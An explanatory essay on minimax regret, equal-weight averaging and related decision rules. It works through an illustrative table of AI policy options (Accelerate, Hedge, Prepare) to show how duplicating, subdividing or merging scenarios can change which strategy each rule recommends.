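# Minimax regret, equal-weight averages and the splitting of AI scenarios

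## Comparing AI strategies across scenarios: the two rules and a worked table

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among strategies when there are no agreed probabilities for the possible futures. The analyst lists a handful of futures, scores each strategy in each one, and calculates how far it falls short of the best strategy in that future. The analyst then picks the strategy whose worst shortfall is smallest. An equal-weight average uses the same scores, but the analyst gives every listed future the same weight and picks the strategy with the highest mean score. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe minimax regret as a common tool of policy analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, and as a good fit for elected officials who may have to justify a decision after the fact.

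Both rules require an analyst to list possible futures. One analyst may list "AI progresses rapidly" as a single scenario, while another lists three kinds of rapid progress separately. If dividing the same futures differently changes the recommended strategy, the recommendation depends partly on the analyst's choice of categories and not only on what is known about AI.

### Why analysts list scenarios instead of assigning probabilities

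The textbook alternative is to give each future a probability and choose the strategy with the best expected result. For AI, those probabilities are hard to set. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) for 2027. Four months earlier, an expert panel called LEAP had put its median date at 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the two forecasts and notes that the *State of AI Report* doesn't define AGI, while LEAP defines it strictly, as AI that outperforms top-decile experts on 90 percent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the 23-year gap may therefore come from different definitions of AGI.

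A shared definition of AGI would probably not remove all of the disagreement about when it will arrive. In the same month, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The sample is too small to establish what the field believes, but it shows that researchers given the same definition can still disagree about the date.

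An analyst who averages forecasts has to decide whose to include. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Some experts also decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low, and another group said that too little is known for any estimate.

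Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, gives two general reasons why planners avoid probabilities. They may lack the data, or the future may depend on human decisions, such as political ones, that nobody has made yet and that planners should not guess. Both reasons apply to AI planning, where governments or the laboratories themselves may still choose to slow development. But Zachary also has reservations about rules that ignore probability, which look suboptimal if one thinks a very likely scenario should count for more than a very unlikely one, and which their users mostly defend on pragmatic grounds.

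The pragmatic case for planning across scenarios is fairly good. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that planners use AGI forecasts to build scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners already work this way, preparing for contingencies whose probability they still dispute. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi starts from much shorter timelines and reaches a similar view, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later.

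### The table

Imagine a government choosing its AI policy for the next few years. A *scenario* is one of the listed ways the future might go, and it fills a column of the table. There are three:

- Plateau: AI capability stalls near its present level.
- Steady: capability keeps improving at a moderate pace.
- Rapid progress: within a few years AI systems overtake human experts at most intellectual work.

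An *option* is a strategy the government can choose, and each option has its own row in the table. Accelerate means building and deploying AI as fast as possible and leaving safeguards for later. Prepare means paying now for safeguards, testing and emergency plans, and accepting slower deployment. Hedge divides the effort between the two. A *payoff* is a number that rates an option's result in a scenario, and higher is better.

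| Payoff | Plateau | Steady | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Prepare | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Their pattern follows a real dispute, and Sarma and colleagues describe the harms each side risks. If transformative AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, dangerous capabilities may become available without safeguards, which is why Accelerate gets a 0 under Rapid progress. Prepare gets a 2 under Plateau because, if transformative AI arrives late or not at all, early and badly designed rules will have burdened small firms more than large ones, obstructed open-source work and discouraged an unknown amount of research.

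Both rules treat these payoffs as quantities, not just rankings. For subtracting or averaging them to be meaningful, a five-point gap under Rapid progress has to matter as much as a five-point gap under Plateau. That is a lot to require of scores that usually come out of a workshop.

### Minimax regret, step by step

An option's *regret* in a scenario is the best payoff available in that scenario minus the option's own payoff. In Plateau the best payoff is Accelerate's 10, so the regrets are 10 − 10 = 0 for Accelerate, 10 − 7 = 3 for Hedge and 10 − 2 = 8 for Prepare. In Steady the best payoff is Accelerate's 8, and the regrets, in the same order, are 0, 1 and 3. In Rapid progress the best payoff is Prepare's 10, and the regrets are 10, 5 and 0.

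An option's *maximum regret* is its largest regret over all listed scenarios, which means the largest number in its row.

| Regret | Plateau | Steady | Rapid progress | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

*Minimax regret* is the rule that picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here it picks Hedge, whose maximum regret is 5, compared with 8 for Prepare and 10 for Accelerate. Hedge is not the best option in any of the three scenarios, but its payoff is never more than 5 below the best. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule in a 1951 paper, which *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) cites for it. Zachary uses the British energy planners' term, "least worst regret", and writes the rule in costs instead of payoffs, which only reverses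 the signs.

A cautious planner could also compare each option's worst payoff, without subtracting anything. On this table that rule picks Hedge too, since the worst payoffs are 0, 5 and 2. But suppose that a recession accompanies the plateau and lowers every option's payoff by eight points, whatever the government does about AI. The Plateau column becomes 2, −1 and −6. Accelerate now has the best worst payoff (0, against −1 for Hedge), so the recommendation has changed because of a loss that no AI strategy could have avoided. The regrets in that column are still 0, 3 and 8, because the best payoff fell by the same eight points as the others. Zachary makes this argument for regret in general, saying that a scenario that is bad for every option should not settle the choice merely by being bad.

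Regret in each column is measured against the best option on the list, so removing one option can change the regrets of the others. Removing Accelerate lowers the best payoff in both Plateau and Steady to 7. Prepare's regrets shrink to 5, 2 and 0, and it ties with Hedge at a maximum regret of 5, although neither option's payoffs have changed. Zachary calls this property dubious. An analyst who wants to know how the scenario list affects the result should therefore hold the options fixed and vary only the columns.

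### The equal-weight average, and what the rules disagree about

The *equal-weight average* is the rule that gives each listed scenario the same weight and picks the highest mean payoff. With three scenarios each weight is one third:

- Accelerate: (10 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 6
- Hedge: (7 + 7 + 5) / 3 = 6.33
- Prepare: (2 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.67

Hedge also has the highest equal-weight average, by a third of a point. Gustafsson calls choosing by equal-weight average the Laplace Rule, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed in the eighteenth century that possibilities should get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. An analyst who uses equal weights only for convenience, without believing that the scenarios are equally likely, will get the same recommendation.

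It is tempting to think that the rules differ because one looks at regrets and the other at payoffs. They don't. Ranking options by mean regret always gives the same order as ranking them by mean payoff, for any table. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s, and b(s) for the best payoff that any option achieves in s. The regret of a in s is then b(s) − u(a, s). Averaging over all the scenarios gives

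mean regret of a = (mean of b over the scenarios) − (mean payoff of a).

The first term on the right does not depend on a, so ranking the options from highest to lowest mean payoff gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest mean regret. In the table, the best payoffs in each scenario are 10, 8 and 10, with a mean of 9.33. Subtracting each option's mean payoff from 9.33 gives mean regrets of 3.33 for Accelerate, 3 for Hedge and 3.67 for Prepare, which are also the row averages in the regret table.

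The argument holds for any fixed probabilities that sum to one, equal or not, because the first term is still a constant. Zachary notes the general result that minimising expected cost is equivalent to minimising expected regret. A planner who is willing to average can therefore ignore regret. Minimax regret differs from averaging because it takes the maximum over the scenarios instead of the mean.

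If Accelerate's payoff in Plateau rises from 10 to 12 and nothing else in the table changes, its mean payoff rises to 6.67 and overtakes Hedge's 6.33. Its mean regret is still 3.33, but that is now the lowest because Hedge's has risen to 3.67. Both means therefore favour Accelerate, while maximum regret still favours Hedge, at 5 against 10 for each of the other two strategies. The rules disagree because averaging lets a large gain under Plateau offset a disaster under Rapid progress, and taking the maximum doesn't. Whether such a gain should count against such a disaster depends on how much risk the government ought to take, which arithmetic can't settle.

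### Three ways to redraw the list

The same contrast between maximum and mean governs what happens when the analyst changes the columns. Three operations need keeping apart.

*Duplicating* a scenario means adding another in which every option has the same payoff as in the first. Suppose the analyst lists "rapid progress through larger training runs" and "rapid progress through better algorithms" as separate scenarios. If the scores depend only on how fast capability grows, both columns contain 0, 5, 10, and the second scenario is a duplicate of the first.

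*Subdividing* replaces one scenario with variants in which the options' payoffs differ. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "economic skeptics", some of whom expect very capable AI soon but think that businesses and institutions will take much longer to put it to use. An analyst who takes this view seriously might replace Rapid progress with two variants, one in which adoption is quick and one in which it lags by a decade. A lag would leave time to add safeguards later, so Accelerate would presumably do better in the slow variant than in the quick one.

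*Merging* does the reverse, replacing several scenarios with one. An analyst whose minister only wants to know whether AGI is coming soon might merge Plateau and Steady into one column called "no AGI soon". Averaging the two gives payoffs of 9 for Accelerate, 7 for Hedge and 3.5 for Prepare. The analyst could instead keep one scenario to represent both. Keeping Steady gives 8, 7 and 5, and keeping Plateau gives 10, 7 and 2.

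People often use "splitting" for both duplicating and subdividing scenarios, which obscures an important difference. Gustafsson uses it only for duplicating. An analyst can tell the two apart by ignoring the scenarios' names and comparing the new columns entry by entry. Two futures are duplicates if every option scores the same in both and distinct if any option scores differently, however similar or different their histories sound. The same pair can therefore be duplicates in one study and distinct in another, depending on which options the analyst compares and how finely the analyst scores them.

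Both rules select Hedge on the table's original three columns. Duplicating a column can change the equal-weight choice but never the minimax-regret choice, while subdividing or merging columns can change both.

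## Duplicating a scenario: what changes under each rule

Suppose the analyst adds a duplicate of Rapid progress, so that the table has four columns and two of them contain 0, 5 and 10. The duplicate adds no information about AI, but it changes the equal-weight choice from Hedge to Prepare, while the minimax-regret choice stays at Hedge.

### Why a duplicate leaves every maximum regret unchanged

As before, u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in scenario s, and b(s) is the best payoff any option has in s. The regret r(a, s) is b(s) − u(a, s), and M(a) is the maximum regret of a over the original list of scenarios. We now add a scenario t that duplicates s, so u(a, t) = u(a, s) for every option a.

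1. Two identical columns have the same largest entry, so b(t) = b(s).
2. Subtracting equal payoffs from equal best payoffs gives equal regrets, so r(a, t) = r(a, s) for every option.
3. The regrets in all the other columns stay as they were, because the best payoff in a column depends only on that column.
4. The new maximum regret of a is the larger of M(a) and r(a, t). But r(a, t) equals r(a, s), which was already in the list and so can't exceed M(a). The maximum is still M(a).

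Adding a duplicate scenario leaves every option's maximum regret unchanged, so minimax regret ranks the options as before. The same is true for any number of duplicates, and an analyst can also delete them without changing the ranking. A rule has *duplication invariance* if adding a duplicate never changes how it ranks the options, so minimax regret has it.

The proof holds only if the two columns match for every option, including any that nobody expects to choose. Suppose the second Rapid column still gives Accelerate 0 and Hedge 5, but gives Prepare 14. The best payoff there is now 14, so Hedge's regret is 9. Prepare's maximum regret is still 8, which makes Prepare the new minimax-regret choice. An analyst who checked only Accelerate and Hedge would have called the column a duplicate.

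Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, also consider measuring regret from the mean or median of all the options' results in a scenario, rather than from the best option's result. The proof holds for both, because identical columns have identical means and medians, but it depends on the analyst then taking the maximum over scenarios. If a planner averages regrets instead, duplicates affect the ranking of options exactly as they do when averaging payoffs, since both averages rank the options the same way.

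### How much weight a duplicate adds to an average

With n scenarios on the list, an equal-weight average gives each of them a weight of 1/n. If one scenario becomes k copies, the list has n + k − 1 columns and each gets 1/(n + k − 1). Together the copies get

k / (n + k − 1).

In the three-scenario table, listing Rapid progress twice raises its weight from a third to a half. Three copies give it 60 percent and ten give it 83 percent. The weight approaches 1 as copies are added, so with enough of them, whichever option does best in the copied scenario must have the highest average. In a longer list, the weight rises by fewer percentage points but still nearly doubles. Duplicating one of 20 scenarios, for example, raises its weight from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

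On this table a single copy is enough to cause trouble, whichever column the analyst copies.

| Mean payoff | Original list | Second Plateau | Second Steady | Second Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Hedge | 6.33 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Prepare | 5.67 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Equal-weight choice | Hedge | Accelerate | Accelerate and Hedge tie | Prepare |
| Minimax-regret choice | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |

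An analyst could therefore use a reasonable-looking list of scenarios to recommend whichever of the three strategies they preferred. They could also skew the recommendation by accident, for instance because the workshop included more people who think about rapid progress and those people wrote more of the scenarios.

A rival overtakes Hedge once the number of extra copies of a scenario exceeds the gap in their total payoffs divided by the rival's lead in that scenario. On the original list, Hedge's payoffs sum to 19 and Prepare's to 17. Each extra Rapid column adds 10 to Prepare and 5 to Hedge, so one copy puts Prepare ahead. Accelerate's payoffs sum to 18. Each extra Steady column adds 8 to Accelerate and 7 to Hedge, so one copy ties them and a second puts Accelerate ahead. A rival with no lead in the copied scenario can't catch up this way.

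If Plateau and Steady split the remaining weight equally, Hedge has the highest mean only when Rapid progress has a weight between about 29 and 41 percent. Duplicating Rapid progress raises its weight from one third, which is inside that range, to one half, which is above it.

Gustafsson gives a smaller example with two scenarios, in which the first option pays 8 and 2 and the second pays 1 and 7. The means are 5 and 4, so the equal-weight average favors the first option. After he splits the second scenario into two duplicates, the means are 4 and 5, and the average favors the second option. Minimax regret selects the first option both times, since its maximum regret is 5 and the second option's is 7.

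An analyst who thinks rapid progress is the most likely future should express that judgement as a numerical weight that others can dispute. Listing the scenario twice in an equal-weight average also gives it more weight, but hides the judgement. Duplicating a scenario doesn't change the result under minimax regret, but that rule also provides no way to account for one scenario being more likely than another.

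### Variants that are almost the same

Workshop participants who score two versions of the same future rarely produce identical columns of payoffs. A *near-duplicate* is a scenario whose payoffs all lie within a small amount e of another scenario's payoffs. The proof for exact duplicates doesn't apply to near-duplicates, but an analyst can use a bound instead.

Let t be a near-duplicate of s. The option that does best in t scores at most e lower in s, so the best payoff in t is at most b(s) + e. By the same argument with s and t swapped, it is at least b(s) − e. The best payoff and any given option's payoff can each change by up to e, and in opposite directions, so regret can change by up to 2e. For example, if Prepare's payoff rises from 10 in Rapid to 11 in a variant, and Hedge's falls from 5 to 4, Hedge's regret rises from 5 to 7.

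Adding any number of such variants to the original scenarios can't lower any option's maximum regret, because every original column is still there, and can't raise it by more than 2e. The *margin* is the gap in maximum regret between the chosen option and the runner-up. In the worst case, the chosen option's maximum regret rises by 2e and the runner-up's stays the same, so the variants can change the choice only if the margin is at most 2e.

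Hedge's maximum regret is 5 and Prepare's is 8. Because of this 3-point margin, Hedge still wins if every payoff in the added variants is less than 1.5 points from the original. A larger limit would not guarantee this. A variant of Rapid that gives Prepare 11.5 and Hedge 3.5 raises Hedge's maximum regret to 8 and ties it with Prepare. With payoffs of 11.6 and 3.4, Hedge's maximum regret is 8.2 and Prepare wins.

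If the variants replace the originals, the runner-up's maximum regret can also fall by up to 2e, so the analyst needs a margin above 4e to be sure the choice won't change. In this table, that requires e below 0.75. Suppose e is 0.8. In the new Rapid column, Prepare's payoff is 10.8 and Hedge's is 4.2. In the new Plateau column, Accelerate's is 9.2 and Prepare's is 2.8. Hedge's maximum regret is then 6.6 and Prepare's is 6.4, so the choice changes from Hedge to Prepare even though no payoff has moved by more than 0.8.

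That example depends on replacing two scenarios at once. When the analyst replaces only one, the 2e limit is enough, because regret in a single column compares both options with the same best payoff. A higher best payoff in some variant raises Hedge's and Prepare's regrets by the same amount, so the gap between them in that column can't shift by more than 2e. An analyst who doesn't want to track which case applies can use 4e throughout; at worst, this is too cautious.

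The bounds are guarantees, so exceeding them doesn't mean that the choice will change. A variant whose three payoffs are all two points higher than Rapid's, for example, leaves the minimax-regret choice unchanged. An analyst can quote the bound before scoring any variants, which is useful when someone objects that the list should have distinguished five kinds of plateau. If the objector agrees that the five kinds would score within a point of each other, adding them can't change the minimax-regret choice. The equal-weight average has no such guarantee, because even an exact duplicate, with e equal to zero, can change its choice.

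### The largest of many noisy scores

The bound doesn't depend on the number of variants, so a hundred near-duplicates within e can't change maximum regret more than the worst one could alone. This can be falsely reassuring, because e has to cover all the variants. If the scores contain random error, the largest error among a hundred variants is usually much bigger than the largest among two.

The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum of independent draws from it is 0 for one draw, about 0.56 for two, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. Suppose the analyst replaces the Rapid column with several variants, and Hedge's regret in them varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Prepare remains the best option in every variant, so its maximum regret is still the 8 it gets from Plateau.

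| Variants of Rapid | Expected maximum regret for Hedge | Chance that it exceeds Prepare's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 percent |
| 2 | 6.1 | 13 percent |
| 10 | 8.1 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 10.0 | above 99 percent |

Hedge is no worse in the table's last row than in its first, because its average regret under rapid progress is 5 throughout. Adding variants only gives the analyst more chances to draw a bad score. With ten variants, Hedge and Prepare are about equally likely to be chosen.

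Adding noisy variants of Rapid progress also pushes the recommendation towards Prepare. Prepare's worst case is Plateau, which still has only one column, so the extra variants don't inflate its maximum regret. Duplicating Rapid pushes the equal-weight average in the same direction. Exact copies don't change minimax regret, but each noisy variant is another chance for a large regret to appear, so on a noisy table the effect can look much like counting copies.

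How much extra variants inflate the maximum regret depends on how the errors are distributed. If Hedge's regret has the same standard deviation of 2 but is spread evenly between about 1.5 and 8.5, the expected maximum over ten variants is about 7.8, and adding more variants cannot raise it above 8.5. With normal errors, the expected maximum has no ceiling, although it grows slowly once there are many variants. Workshop scores on a ten-point scale are bounded, but regret on that scale can still be anywhere from 0 to 10.

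How the analyst should respond depends on why the scores differ. If ten panels have scored what they all regard as the same future, the differences are mostly error, and averaging the ten scores for each option before calculating any regrets removes most of it. The average of Hedge's ten regrets has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so Prepare's 8 is almost five standard deviations away. If the variants describe futures that really would treat the options differently, the largest regret is real information, and averaging would discard it. An analyst who can't tell which case applies should at least report how many variants each maximum was taken over.

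*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) found that water-planning studies built on narrative scenarios generally use about three to nine, while studies that sample scenarios numerically use roughly 100 to 15,000. With nine narratives spread over several futures, the drift is a modest problem. With 15,000 sampled scenarios, it is much less serious than the number suggests. A computer model that gives the same output each time for the same inputs adds no random scoring error, and when the inputs stay inside fixed ranges, extra runs mostly bring the analyst closer to the true largest regret in those ranges. The danger is greatest when an analyst scores many variants by judgement or with a simulation that has random elements, as could easily happen if someone asked a language model to generate and score a few hundred AI futures.

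### Other summaries that analysts report

Two other rules also use each option's extreme payoffs. Maximin picks the option with the best worst payoff. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs, with more weight on the best if the planner is more optimistic. Duplicating a scenario affects neither rule, because a repeated column can't introduce a new highest or lowest payoff. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) gives theorems that characterise both rules, and their conditions include duplication invariance, under the name "deletion of repetitious states".

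The remaining summaries in the table below all depend on how many scenarios have regrets above or below some value. *Median regret* is the middle value of an option's regrets when sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle values when the number of regrets is even. The *90th-percentile regret* is the smallest value that at least 90 percent of the option's regrets don't exceed. For both, the analyst picks the option with the lowest figure. The *share of scenarios with tolerable regret* is the fraction of scenarios in which an option's regret is no more than a set tolerance, here 4, and the analyst picks the option with the highest share.

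| Summary | Choice on original list | With a second Plateau | With a second Rapid | Ignores duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge | Yes |
| Maximin | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge | Yes |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.4 on the best payoff | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge | Yes |
| Equal-weight average | Hedge | Accelerate | Prepare | No |
| Median regret | Accelerate | Accelerate | Prepare | No |
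| 90th-percentile regret | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge | No |
| Share with regret of 4 or less | Three-way tie | Accelerate and Hedge tie | Prepare | No |

Median regret behaves worst here. On the original list, Accelerate's regrets are 0, 0 and 10, so its median is 0 and it wins, and its disastrous result under Rapid progress has no effect. Adding a second Rapid column changes the regrets to 0, 0, 10 and 10. Accelerate's median rises to 5 and Hedge's rises from 3 to 4, while Prepare's falls from 3 to 1.5. The redundant column therefore switches the recommendation from Accelerate to Prepare, the strategy at the opposite extreme.

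A median over scenarios counts duplicates. The rule that Anderson and Zachary call minimax median regret can be confused with it, but their rule ignores duplicates because it takes the median over the options within each scenario and then the maximum over scenarios.

The 90th percentile looks safe in the table only because the list is so short. With fewer than ten scenarios, no scenario can fall in the worst tenth, and the 90th-percentile regret is just the maximum regret. If the analyst lists Rapid progress eight times, alongside one Plateau and one Steady, there are ten scenarios and each option can disregard its single worst. Prepare disregards the 8 it gets in Plateau, which leaves it with 3, while Hedge still has 5, so Prepare wins. Eight copies of Plateau would instead let Accelerate disregard its 10 under Rapid progress, and it would win with a 90th-percentile regret of 0. (Statistical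 software often interpolates between neighbouring values, which makes the switch happen at a different number of copies.)

With a tolerance of 4, each option passes in two of the three scenarios. Hedge and Accelerate fail under Rapid, and Prepare fails under Plateau. Repeating the Rapid column breaks the tie, giving Prepare three passes out of four while the others still have two.

A different tolerance makes the share much more stable. At 5, Hedge passes in every scenario, while each of the other options still fails in at least one. Duplicating scenarios therefore can't take Hedge below 100 percent or bring a rival up to it. The same is true of any tolerance from 5 up to, but not including, 8, because Hedge's maximum regret is 5 and the next smallest is 8. An analyst who reports shares can easily check whether the winning option passes in every scenario and no rival does. If so, duplication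 can't change which option wins.

### Breaking ties by the next-worst regret

Minimax regret sometimes ranks two options equally. A natural way to break the tie is to compare their second-largest regrets, then their third-largest, and so on, but the rule is then no longer duplication invariant.

Removing Accelerate from the table produces such a tie, with regrets of 0, 0 and 5 for Hedge and 5, 2 and 0 for Prepare. Hedge's next-worst regret is 0 and Prepare's is 2, so the tie-breaker picks Hedge. If a second Rapid column is added, Hedge's two largest regrets become 5 and 5 while Prepare's are still 5 and 2, so the tie-breaker picks Prepare. Plain minimax regret gives a tie in both cases.

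A regret of 5 that occurs twice gives the same maximum as one that occurs once, but it changes a list of regrets in descending order. Gustafsson notes the same failure in the leximin rule, which applies this kind of tie-breaking to worst payoffs instead of regrets. To avoid this, an analyst could break ties by comparing only each option's single worst payoff. In the example, this favours Hedge, 5 to 2, however many times each scenario appears.

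### What robust decision making studies use

In robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, analysts run a model over many possible futures and look for strategies that do well enough across a wide range of them. They have sometimes used minimax regret, but more commonly they use some form of the domain criterion, which favours the strategy that meets a standard in the most futures. That standard can be a limit on regret. The usual RDM summary is therefore close to the share in the table above, and duplicating a scenario can change it.

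*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) analyses eleven measures that planners use to compare options across scenarios. Duplicating a scenario can change seven of them, which use means, sums, percentiles or shares. The other four are maximin, maximax (which picks the option with the best best case), Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. Duplicates don't affect these because they depend only on an option's largest or smallest results. The paper points out that measures based on a mean or a sum in effect give every scenario equal weight. The share of scenarios that meet a threshold is also a mean, of ones for passes and zeros for failures.

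Their classification also shows why it isn't enough to ask how many scenarios enter the final calculation. It lists minimax regret and 90th-percentile regret together as measures that use a single scenario for each option. But finding the worst scenario requires only comparisons, while finding the 90th-percentile scenario requires counting how many scenarios lie on either side of it.

In a study with thousands of sampled futures, nobody deliberately enters the same scenario twice. But a sampling scheme that draws more points from one part of the range has much the same effect, because it adds near-duplicates that shift the share of passes towards the results in that part. The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail and colleagues tested different sets of scenarios on a stylised problem in which a town decides how much pollution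 to release into a lake. The choice of scenarios strongly affected the options' robustness values but had relatively little effect on their ranking. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) reports that the robustness rankings of water users did differ with the design of the scenario sample. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin, also found that different groups of climate scenarios favoured solutions that differed in important ways. None of these studies isolates duplication from other changes to the list, so they show only that the make-up of a large sample can matter.

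The reassuring result from the lake also needs care, because two rankings can agree closely and still have different top options. McPhail and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of options and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. With 20 options there are 190 pairs, so if only the top two swap places, the correlation is still about 0.99, but the recommendation changes. A planner who will choose only one option should check whether the winner changed before looking at the correlation.

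*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five robustness measures on a European energy policy and sensibly argues that analysts should use several. But a mean, a median and a share of passes will all respond to a repeated scenario and may well move together, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the list of scenarios has distorted the result. Comparing maximum regret with the share of passes is more informative, because adding or removing an exact duplicate can change the share of passes but not maximum regret.

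Some analysts try to keep near-duplicates out from the start. An early RDM comparison of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, for example, used a search algorithm to find the most diverse set of model inputs that fitted the historical data, which produced 1,611 futures. But two futures with quite different energy prices and growth rates can still have nearly the same payoffs. A more direct check is to compare the payoff columns, drop any that lie within a chosen distance e of one already kept, and recalculate the share.

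## Whether a sound rule must ignore duplicates

Minimax regret ignores duplicate scenarios, while the equal-weight average counts them. This difference favours minimax regret only if a good rule should ignore duplicates, which decision theorists have argued about since the early 1950s.

### The case for the requirement

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. One of those axioms, column duplication, is duplication invariance under another name. Arrow and Hurwicz imposed the same requirement in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977). They wanted a criterion that doesn't presuppose a fixed list of states of nature, the usual term in this literature for scenarios.

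The argument for the axiom is that listing a state twice adds no information. A planner who switches from Hedge to Prepare because the table lists Rapid progress twice acts as if the second listing were new information about AI. Maskin thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any of the other thirteen properties he considers in his discussion of numerical payoffs, because it ensures that dividing a state into substates doesn't affect the decision. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Gustafsson cites, calls the axiom indispensable and asks why someone who knows nothing about the states should accept that two copies of a state are different and equally probable.

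### Why only the best and worst payoffs are left

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that duplication invariance, together with three other conditions, makes a rule disregard most of the table. The other conditions look mild:

- Menu independence: the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Symmetry: relabelling the scenarios changes nothing.
- Weak dominance: an option that is at least as good as another in every scenario ranks at least as high.

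A rule that meets all four conditions can compare options only by their best and worst payoffs. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof. The proof runs as follows for Accelerate, which pays 10, 8 and 0.

1. Imagine an option that pays 10 in one scenario and 0 in another, and a rival that pays 0 and 10. They differ only in how the scenarios are labelled, so by symmetry they tie.
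2. Duplicate the scenario in which the rival does well. The payoffs become 10, 0, 0 and 0, 10, 10, and by duplication invariance the options still tie.
3. By symmetry again, 0, 10, 10 ties with 10, 10, 0. So 10, 0, 0 also ties with 10, 10, 0.
4. By weak dominance, Accelerate's 10, 8, 0 ranks no lower than 10, 0, 0 and no higher than 10, 10, 0. Those two tie, so Accelerate ties with both.

Accelerate would therefore have the same rank with any payoff from 0 to 10 in Steady. Menu independence allows the proof to add imaginary options and later remove them.

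This is a serious drawback. Prepare has the same best payoff as Accelerate and a better worst one, so every rule that meets the four conditions ranks Prepare at least as high. That would still be true if the analyst added twenty different scenarios in which Accelerate scores 10 and Prepare scores 2. A reader commenting below the blog post fairly concludes that a planner who refuses to give scenarios probabilities has no principled way to weight the payoffs between the best and the worst.

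Further axioms narrow the family to particular rules. Maskin restates two of Milnor's theorems, which replace weak dominance with the requirement that the rule never choose an option that is worse than another in every scenario. If the choice also doesn't depend on the units or zero point of the payoff scale, and doesn't jump when payoffs change slightly, only Hurwicz's rule is left. If α is its weight on the best payoff, as in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), the rule picks Hedge on the AI table when α is below one half and Prepare when α is above it. To get maximin, Milnor replaces the condition about units with the requirement that if two options tie for best, an option whose payoff is halfway between theirs in every scenario is also among the best.

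Doing away with the list of scenarios doesn't help. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, describe each option only by the set of its possible consequences, so no consequence can appear twice. They keep menu independence and add one axiom: if everything one option might lead to is better than anything another might lead to, adding the same further consequence to both must not put the worse one ahead. Again only the best and worst consequences matter. The planner also loses information. If one option brings the best outcome in one scenario and the third-best in another, while its rival brings the second-best and the worst, the first option is better in both scenarios, but the sets don't show this. The planner can't calculate regret from the sets either, because regret compares options within a scenario.

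### How minimax regret escapes

Minimax regret has duplication invariance and still uses the payoffs between an option's best and worst. It can do so because it lacks menu independence. Hedge and Prepare tied once Accelerate was removed, and adding an option can even change the winner.

Suppose someone adds Halt, a complete stop to AI development, with payoffs of 0 in Plateau, 0 in Steady and 14 in Rapid progress. The best payoff under Rapid progress rises from 10 to 14, so regret there rises from 5 to 9 for Hedge and from 0 to 4 for Prepare. Prepare's maximum regret is still the 8 it gets in Plateau. Adding Halt therefore moves the minimax-regret choice from Hedge to Prepare, even though Halt's own maximum regret of 10 is too high for it to be chosen.

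The same trade-off appears in a wider comparison. The slides from TU Delft list an axiom called bonus invariance, under which adding a constant to every entry in a column shouldn't change the recommendation. Minimax regret satisfies it, as the recession example showed, and so does the equal-weight average.

| Rule | Menu independence | Bonus invariance | Duplication invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
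| Equal-weight average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin and Hurwicz | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule could have a "yes" in all three columns without giving up something more basic. Milnor proved that the only rule satisfying menu independence, bonus invariance, symmetry and the ban on choosing an option that is worse everywhere is the equal-weight average, which counts duplicates.

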